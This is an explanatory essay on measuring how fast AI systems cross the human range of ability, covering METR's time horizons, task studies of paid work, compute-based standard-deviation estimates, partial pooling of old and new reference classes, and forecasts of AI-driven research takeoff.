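METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then tries each task six times, in a scaffold that METR picks for it, and a program scores the results. METR fits this curve for each model:

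ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, and α and β are the numbers that best fit the model's results. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The slope β averages about 0.6 in METR's data. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

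The two hours are a person's working time, and the model is usually several times faster. That person is closer to a new hire than to somebody who knows the project well. A model with a two-hour horizon averages a 50% success rate across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

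A time horizon doesn't place a model in the human range. METR tested professionals but no beginners, so its data can't show how long models took to cross that range. The data do offer a rough human baseline. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, notes that METR's professionals succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, the same as the best models in early 2025. But many of them gave up early or lacked the right expertise, and METR's pay scheme encouraged them to move on quickly, so early 2025 is probably too early a crossing date.

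### Horizons since GPT-4

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold, doubling every four to five months. METR itself estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019 and possibly four months from 2024 on.

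The latest figures are very uncertain because METR ran short of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March Cotra thought this was much too low. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the record and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

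In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

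The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with realistic errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

However, each doubling of the time horizon doesn't represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent speed-up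 in 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range, but that can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve.

### Other fields

METR's tasks are mostly software, so in July 2025 its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. It combined published scores with measured or estimated human times.

| Kind of work | Time horizon | Doubling time |
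|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest math, software | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

The preliminary analysis put the time horizon for computer use about 100 times below those for the other fields. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would reach a given horizon a little over two years after software. METR also judged it to be about two years behind. These fields would cross a given level at different times, but closer together than chess and Go did.

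Self-driving is an exception to this pattern. At its doubling time, a hundredfold improvement takes about 11 years. That estimate is based on Tesla, which is only one company and not the leader in driverless cars, so it may understate how fast the field is improving. But self-driving is the only physical work in the study.

The study probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so they are also easy to train on, and METR suspects that researchers tend to write benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing. The computer-use estimate is also uncertain because METR had only overall scores for one of its main tests and had to assume the slope.

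Time horizons are meaningful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't true in every field. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

### Chess programs with day-long horizons

The researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that a horizon from a single field can be misleading. As Ho relates, the same kind of analysis applied to chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and would give modern chess programs horizons of decades.

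The figures are speculative. They require a rule that converts a chess rating into human thinking time, and Ho acknowledges that there is no evidence of how well people play when given years to consider a game. But any plausible rule would give a large number, because chess programs of that period already played at master level or above, even though they could not do ordinary tasks such as writing a letter. Some researchers at the time thought that solving chess would bring them close to general AI, so they might have taken a day-long chess horizon seriously.

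Software could be misleading in the same way if it is the task that AI happens to be best at. METR's study of other benchmarks partly answers this objection. In 1992, a list of horizons by field would have had one very long horizon and almost nothing else, whereas in 2025 the same general models had horizons of an hour or more in several fields. Besiroglu's example is still a good reason not to carry the *level* of a horizon from one field to another, but it is a weaker objection to carrying over the *growth rate*, which was similar in most of the fields METR looked at.

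### What experienced workers accepted

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from a US government database that divides occupations into 18,786 tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. The sample therefore leans toward work that suits language models, and its results don't apply to mostly physical tasks.

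GPT-5 turned each remaining task into short, self-contained scenarios. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded to the scenarios in at most 700 words. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that a scenario was realistic and graded five responses to it, without knowing that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant good enough to use without edits, 8 meant as good as an average worker, and 9 meant better than an average worker. The workers also estimated how long the task would take a person.

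The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. Workers rated 60 percent of the responses good enough to use, 50 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T,

where p is the chance that a response is good enough to use and T is the task's length in minutes. By this formula, models do an acceptable job on 63 percent of one-hour tasks and 57 percent of ten-hour tasks, so length makes surprisingly little difference.

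Success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the text-based parts of installation and repair. Success clearly fell as tasks got longer in half of the 22 occupational groups, but had no clear relationship with task length in the other half.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could become able to do a job's tasks. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding in a short time. In a rising tide, they get gradually better at everything. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Models from 2025 did better than earlier ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and across most occupations. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

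The apparent speed of this progress depends heavily on how it is measured. Raising the success rate from 60 to 70 percent increases the log-odds, the left side of the formula, by 0.44. Because the curve is so flat, that increase is equivalent to handling tasks about 43 times as long at the same success rate, with task length doubling every 2.7 months. This looks faster than METR's trend, yet the share of failures takes more than two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the success rate because, when the curve is almost flat, a trivial improvement can correspond to an enormous gain in task length.

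They estimate that, if the trend continues, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, and better than an average worker 78 to 91 percent of the time. They treat these figures as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to slow.

The quality grades also allow a rough estimate of traversal time, which METR's data do not. The study's trend implies that the log-odds of a better-than-average response rise by about 0.47 a year, which would take the share of such responses from 27 to 60 percent in about three years. So roughly three years separate models that do 60 percent of these tasks acceptably from models that do 60 percent of them better than an average worker. This covers only the middle of the human range, because the scale starts at usable work and ends well below the best person in the field. For the whole crossing to take several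 decades, progress through the parts above and below would have to be far slower.

### Steep or flat

METR and MIT FutureTech agree that models are improving quickly at many kinds of work, but they disagree about how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in length, four times the drop in their own data. METR's fits for single models are steeper, at about 2.0, probably because combining weak and strong models flattens the curve. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds on 60 percent of one-hour tasks.

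| Drop in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (MIT FutureTech) | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 1.08 (METR's data, refitted) | 60% | 34% | 15% |
| 2.0 (METR's average for single models) | 60% | 17% | 3% |

Success rates should fall steeply as tasks get longer if long tasks are a series of steps and a single error ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 90 percent of ten-step tasks but about 37 percent of hundred-step tasks.

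Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the difference. They think the main reason is the kind of work. Finding a subtle bug has one right answer, whereas a manager can accept many versions of a staff memo.

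The format of the MIT study may matter at least as much. A tenth of its tasks take a person 25 hours or more, and much of that time is usually spent finding information, working in files and dealing with other people. The scenarios supplied all the information and asked for a page or so of text. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out work with files, software and repeated contact with others. Their flat curve may therefore reflect how hard it is to write the final answer more than how hard it is to do the whole job.

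### Whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests models on tasks that are closer to complete pieces of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and the tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the models' output with an expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in about 48 percent of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

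The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. The best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5 percent of them. The agents tested are now out of date, but the figure can be compared with the GDPval result from the previous month.

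Length accounts for only part of the gap. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as the GDPval tasks. Even with METR's steep slope, a model that succeeds 48 percent of the time on seven-hour tasks should succeed about 21 percent of the time on 29-hour tasks. The rest of the gap must come from the work itself, which often involved video, 3D models and several files that had to fit together, and perhaps from stricter grading. In late 2025, models were near expert level at producing documents and close to useless at much other paid computer work. This is closer than the exam results to the old pattern, in which AI entered the human range at different times in different fields.

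Models also look less capable in newer tests on real work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Performance on that task had still improved in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. These results fit the Policy Lab's estimate that the best models still trail experts on long computer tasks.

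### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best recent evidence on how quickly AI is improving at real work comes from inside OpenAI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, the company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Those figures imply a time horizon of a little over two hours, about the same as GPT-5's on METR's tasks in August 2025. Real research work at OpenAI therefore seems to run about 14 months behind METR's benchmark. The pace of improvement is similar. The rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months increased the log-odds by 1.05, as METR's average slope and a four-month doubling time would predict. The match may be partly luck, since staff choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose harder ones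 as models improve. But it suggests that benchmark progress carries over to this kind of work after a year or so.

Even within one company's research, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the weaker skill improves at the average pace, it will reach the stronger one's current level in about 16 months. A gap of that size is consistent with many kinds of work crossing the human range within a few years of each other.

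Employers usually need more than 50 percent reliability, and the evidence is less encouraging at higher levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Lengths extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, although four months is a short record. If the slower growth continues, models could soon do most research tasks some of the time but take many years to do them reliably enough to work unsupervised.

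## Forecasts that combine old and new evidence

The game histories, the benchmark records and the studies of paid work suggest different speeds for AI crossing the human range. To combine this evidence, a forecaster needs a common scale and a rule for weighting each part.

### Turning percentiles into standard deviations

One possible scale is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 84 percent of people score below the point one standard deviation above the average, and about 98 percent score below the point two standard deviations above it.

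*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how many standard deviations AI gains relative to people each time *effective compute* grows tenfold. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It grows tenfold if, for example, a company uses four times as much computation and its new methods need only 40 percent as much for the same result. Greenblatt published the estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and calls the post speculative.

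The first estimate compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams by converting their percentiles to standard deviations. On the LSAT, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile, 0.25 standard deviations below the average test-taker. GPT-4's published score was at the 88th percentile, 1.17 above average, so the gap is about 1.4. Greenblatt gets 1.2 by using a version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images, since GPT-3.5 couldn't either. That version scored at about the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 above average.

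The gains on Greenblatt's other exams range from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so each tenfold increase raised scores by about 1 standard deviation.

Greenblatt's list leaves out exams on which GPT-4 made no progress, such as GRE Writing, where both models scored at about the 54th percentile. The result also depends on who took the exam. On the plastic surgery exam, the same models scored at the 3rd and 97th percentiles, a gap of 3.8 standard deviations, mostly because the residents' scores varied so little.

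### Gains per tenfold increase

Greenblatt makes three more estimates from very different evidence.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | What grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | Effective training compute |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3 | about 1 | Effective compute for reinforcement learning |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4, perhaps nearer 1 without search during play | Computation within one training run |
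| Human brain size | 2 to 6 | Brain volume, converted to training compute |

OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. Each model was about 1 standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and on AIME, a mathematics contest. The programming gain from o1 to o3 may have been larger, because OpenAI's paper on competitive programming puts o1 at the 89th percentile and o3 at the 99.8th, about 1.7 standard deviations apart. That estimate is imprecise, because small differences in percentile matter more near the top. Moving o3 from the 99.8th percentile to the 99.9th would add another 0.2 standard deviations.

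Greenblatt estimated AlphaGo Zero's rate of progress from a chart of one training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for a little less than three times the computation, or around 4 for a tenfold increase. But comparing two moments in one run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and the larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead when it played, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to 1 without that search.

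The brain estimate starts from the weak correlation between brain volume and IQ. An increase of one standard deviation in brain volume is about 12 percent, and is associated with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. About 20 increases of 12 percent multiply volume by ten, so a brain ten times as large would have an IQ about 6 standard deviations higher. If brain volume corresponds to a model's size, the estimate for ten times the computation falls to 3 standard deviations, because developers usually use part of the extra computation to train on more data.

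This calculation extends a pattern among ordinary people far beyond any brain that has existed. It also has the problem Grace raised with the rocket cars. Harmful mutations and aging can shrink a brain and also damage it in other ways, so size may not explain all of the correlation. Greenblatt gives the AI results more weight, but the brain estimate still raises the overall figure somewhat.

Greenblatt expects progress near the top of the human range to be slower than a constant gain in standard deviations would predict, because of how long AI has taken to cross that range in the past.

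### Progress per year on a virology test

A reader of Greenblatt's post made a similar estimate per year instead of per tenfold increase, using a test of practical virology that ranks each model against human experts. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile of experts, and o3, from April 2025, scored at the 94th. A line through six models' scores gives a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations a year.

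The reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November. With the later date, the gain is about 1.1 standard deviations a year. At the original rate, AI would take about three and a half years to go from the average virologist to the best of a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above average. This is only one test, and the experts are a narrower group than the people who take the LSAT, so a standard deviation among them probably represents a smaller difference in ability.

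### Why compute might be a better unit than years

The best person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. If general AI gains 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from the average person to that level would take nearly five tenfold increases. At Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, crossing the human range in chess took between eight and nine tenfold increases.

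Chess took about ten times as many years as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's tiers suggest for language models, but less than twice as many tenfold increases.

Most of the difference comes from how fast the inputs grew. Chess programs' computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, while the virology and exam estimates together suggest that the effective compute behind language models grew by roughly 0.9. Crossing the 4.75 standard deviations would take 34 years at the chess rate but a little over five at the language-model rate. A forecaster could therefore accept the chess record as evidence about the gain from each tenfold increase in compute and still expect general AI to cross the human range in a few years.

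The relationship between computing power and performance also looks similar in the two records. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power accompanied roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For example, a tenfold increase improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) likewise assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

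Measuring progress by compute also helps if compute starts to grow more slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a detailed model of how AI might automate AI research, forecasts a significant chance that limits on chips, investment and energy will soon slow this growth. Extending today's yearly gains would then overestimate progress, whereas a forecast based on compute could use the new growth rate and keep the same gain per tenfold increase in compute.

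### What compute leaves out

Thompson and colleagues' chess figure measures the computing power a program used while playing, whereas effective compute, the measure used for language models, covers training. The older chess programs needed little or no training. Effective compute also includes better algorithms, which the chess figure doesn't count separately. Counting them would raise the chess figure above nine tenfold increases. The engineers behind Deep Blue expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed alone, which implies more than ten tenfold increases for the full range.

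The mismatch can be large, as in Go. Thompson and colleagues found that ratings rose 246 points per tenfold increase in computation across the history of Go programs. AlphaGo Zero gained about 1,600 points between hours 15 and 40 of the training run that Greenblatt examined, or roughly 3,800 points per tenfold increase. Even allowing for differences between the rating scales, added computation raised ratings far more within one run of a good method than across decades of mostly worse ones.

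Forecasters also can't know in advance how much compute a new idea will be worth. Go programmers needed Monte Carlo tree search and then neural networks. Researchers can later work out how much extra compute the older methods would have needed to match these new ones, if any amount would have been enough. But in 2000 nobody could have used that number to predict when the next idea would arrive.

Of the six old cases, Thompson and colleagues cover only chess and Go, so the others can't simply be converted from years to compute.

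The unit is also getting harder to apply to new models. Ho and colleagues found that AI capability rose in a straight line over time, although their method used no information about dates or compute. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, and developers had probably not focused on it in reinforcement learning.

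Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the speed-up may have come from companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it uses most of their training compute. If so, counting compute correctly would explain the change. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now doubt that total training compute alone determines how capable a model is, since developers can divide it in many ways.

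### An illustration of partial pooling

*Partial pooling* is a statistical method that uses one group of cases to inform an estimate about another, weighted by how alike the groups are. The following example uses round numbers for illustration.

The four cases in the old group are chess (49 years), Go (30), draughts (38) and ImageNet (3). Their geometric mean is about 20 years. A geometric mean suits cases that differ by large ratios because it treats a crossing twice as long as the average and one half as long as equally far from it. For the new group, the Policy Lab's tiers give about 5 years from the average human to the top performer, half of which are still projected.

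If w is the weight on the old record, the pooled forecast is

T = 20^w × 5^(1 − w).

| Weight on the old record | Forecast traversal time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years |
| 1/2 | 10 years |
| 1 | 20 years |

A forecaster can get the weight from how uncertain each figure is. On a logarithmic scale, let v_old be the variance among the old cases and v_new the variance that represents doubt about the five-year figure. Then

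w = v_new / (v_new + v_old).

The old cases typically differ from their average by a factor of about 3.6. A forecaster who gives that average a weight of one half must be just as unsure of the five-year figure, so that neither 17 months nor 18 years would be surprising for general AI. If the forecaster instead thinks the five-year figure is typically right to within a factor of two, the weight on the old average falls to 0.22 and the forecast is about 7 years.

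The chess range behind these numbers is much wider than the ImageNet range, and the Policy Lab's range comes from tests that leave out most kinds of work.

The forecast also depends on which group ImageNet belongs to. Moving ImageNet from the old group to the language models raises the old average to 38 years and lowers the new average to about 4 years. The forecast at equal weights is then 12 years instead of 10, so the move changes the old average much more than it changes the pooled forecast.

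Some kinds of evidence should move the weight much more than others. A hundred more benchmark crossings by the same few models would barely change it, because their effective sample size is so small. These results would matter more:

- General models quickly reach expert level in work that nobody has trained them for or written benchmarks about. This would lower the weight on the old record.
- Models reach the Policy Lab's top tier at about the projected date of October 2027. The five-year figure would then describe a finished crossing, so v_new should shrink.
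- Progress on long projects stalls, or every field turns out to need years of separate work. This would raise the weight, because the old programs advanced in that way.
- A new method replaces language models. The five-year figure would then describe the wrong technology, so v_new should grow.

### Keeping, replacing or pooling

The old record is still worth using because it contains the only crossings of the human range from bottom to top by separately built systems. Language models' results come largely from tests that are easy to grade and train on. Besiroglu's chess example shows the risk of judging other fields by the one where AI does best. AI agents did very badly on freelance projects in late 2025. A slow crossing remains plausible for work such as nursing, management and driving.

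This argument is much weaker for technical tests. A 20-year crossing that began in December 2022 would reach its midpoint in late 2032 if progress were steady, but the Policy Lab estimates that models reached the level of a domain expert, about halfway up its scale, in May 2025.

The best evidence for replacing the old reference class comes from chess. Counting from o3, general models have moved through the human range in chess roughly 14 times as fast as the old programs did. The range is the same, so its width can't explain the difference. Much faster growth in effective compute can explain a good part of it, and that growth helps in many fields at once. But foundation models are only one technology, and they learned chess partly from records left by people and older programs. Replacing the old class therefore makes most sense for fields with plenty of text, checkable results and no need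 for a body.

Pooling suits a forecaster who has to make predictions about all the other fields. It keeps a few fast results from producing too much confidence, and it requires the forecaster to put a number on how similar the groups are, which others can then dispute.

But a pooled average can be misleading. Suppose a field is equally likely to behave like the language model tests and take 5 years or to behave like the old cases and take 20. The table gives 10 years, which is wrong in both situations. A government that needs 8 years to prepare would plan around the 10-year estimate and have a 50 percent chance of being 3 years late. It would do better to plan for both possibilities and choose separate weights for tested and untested fields.

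### From traversal time to takeoff

Chess programs didn't speed up after they passed the best humans. Rybka was rated 2902 in 2006, and Thompson and colleagues put the best program of July 2021 at 3547. That is about 43 points a year, close to the long-run average of 38, although the ratings come from different lists. Becoming superhuman didn't change the pace of research because chess programs were no help in designing better chess programs. General AI, however, might help a great deal in designing better AI.

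Forecasters can still use the time AI takes to cross the human range as a starting estimate of its pace. The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. At a constant pace, getting from the best human to superintelligence takes twice as long as getting from the median professional to the best human.

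Suppose the Policy Lab's domain expert represents the median professional. Models are projected to take 29 months to get from there to the top performer, and doubling that gives 58 months for the next stage at the same pace. Chess programs took at least 14 years to get from master to champion, and doubling that gives 28 years. If AI made research three times as fast, these figures would fall to about 19 months and a little over nine years. The choice of reference class would still change the forecast by a factor of nearly six, but the gap would shrink from 23 years to less than 8.

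An earlier compute-based forecast from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, starts lower in the range. It estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. In its model, which included AI's own contribution to research, the median time between these two levels was three years. If computing power grew at the rate it did for chess programs, a 10,000-fold increase would take almost 29 years.

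Forecasters also have to avoid counting AI's help twice. People did nearly all the research behind the old chess record, but AI now writes code for the people who build new models, so recent progress may already include some of the speed-up from AI. Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, where the average was 4 times, and a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2 times. Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

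That wait is the basis of the main objection to a very fast takeoff. As *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents it, researchers need computing power to run the experiments that show them what works. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point. New ideas also get harder to find, so each further advance would need more experiments. If this is right, AI could reach the top of the human range in AI research without making later progress much faster.

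The AI Futures Project tries to settle part of this question with data on how AI has crossed the human range. Its forecast depends heavily on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI fully automates AI research, better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste. Progress accelerates only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

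AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast by some of the same people, first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then allowed for AI's help. In it, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 70 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 8 and 6, and infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total. In the median case of the 2025 model, where only taste improves, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, so if the first took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17, and later ones would take longer still.

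Most of that change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. The record of past crossings therefore made a published takeoff forecast slower, but a fast takeoff remained possible, since doublings still sped up in 38 percent of the simulations. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 60 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. The model's estimate was 43 percent, but the model left out automated chip production and other ways for AI to speed up the supply of hardware.

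The August 2026 update moved partly in the other direction. Lifland raised the estimated speed of improvement in AI's research taste by about a tenth because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. If AI's taste is much worse on research that nobody can quickly check, these results will overstate how much AI can speed up its own development. The update also began to count the time companies need to train a new model after each improvement in methods, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.
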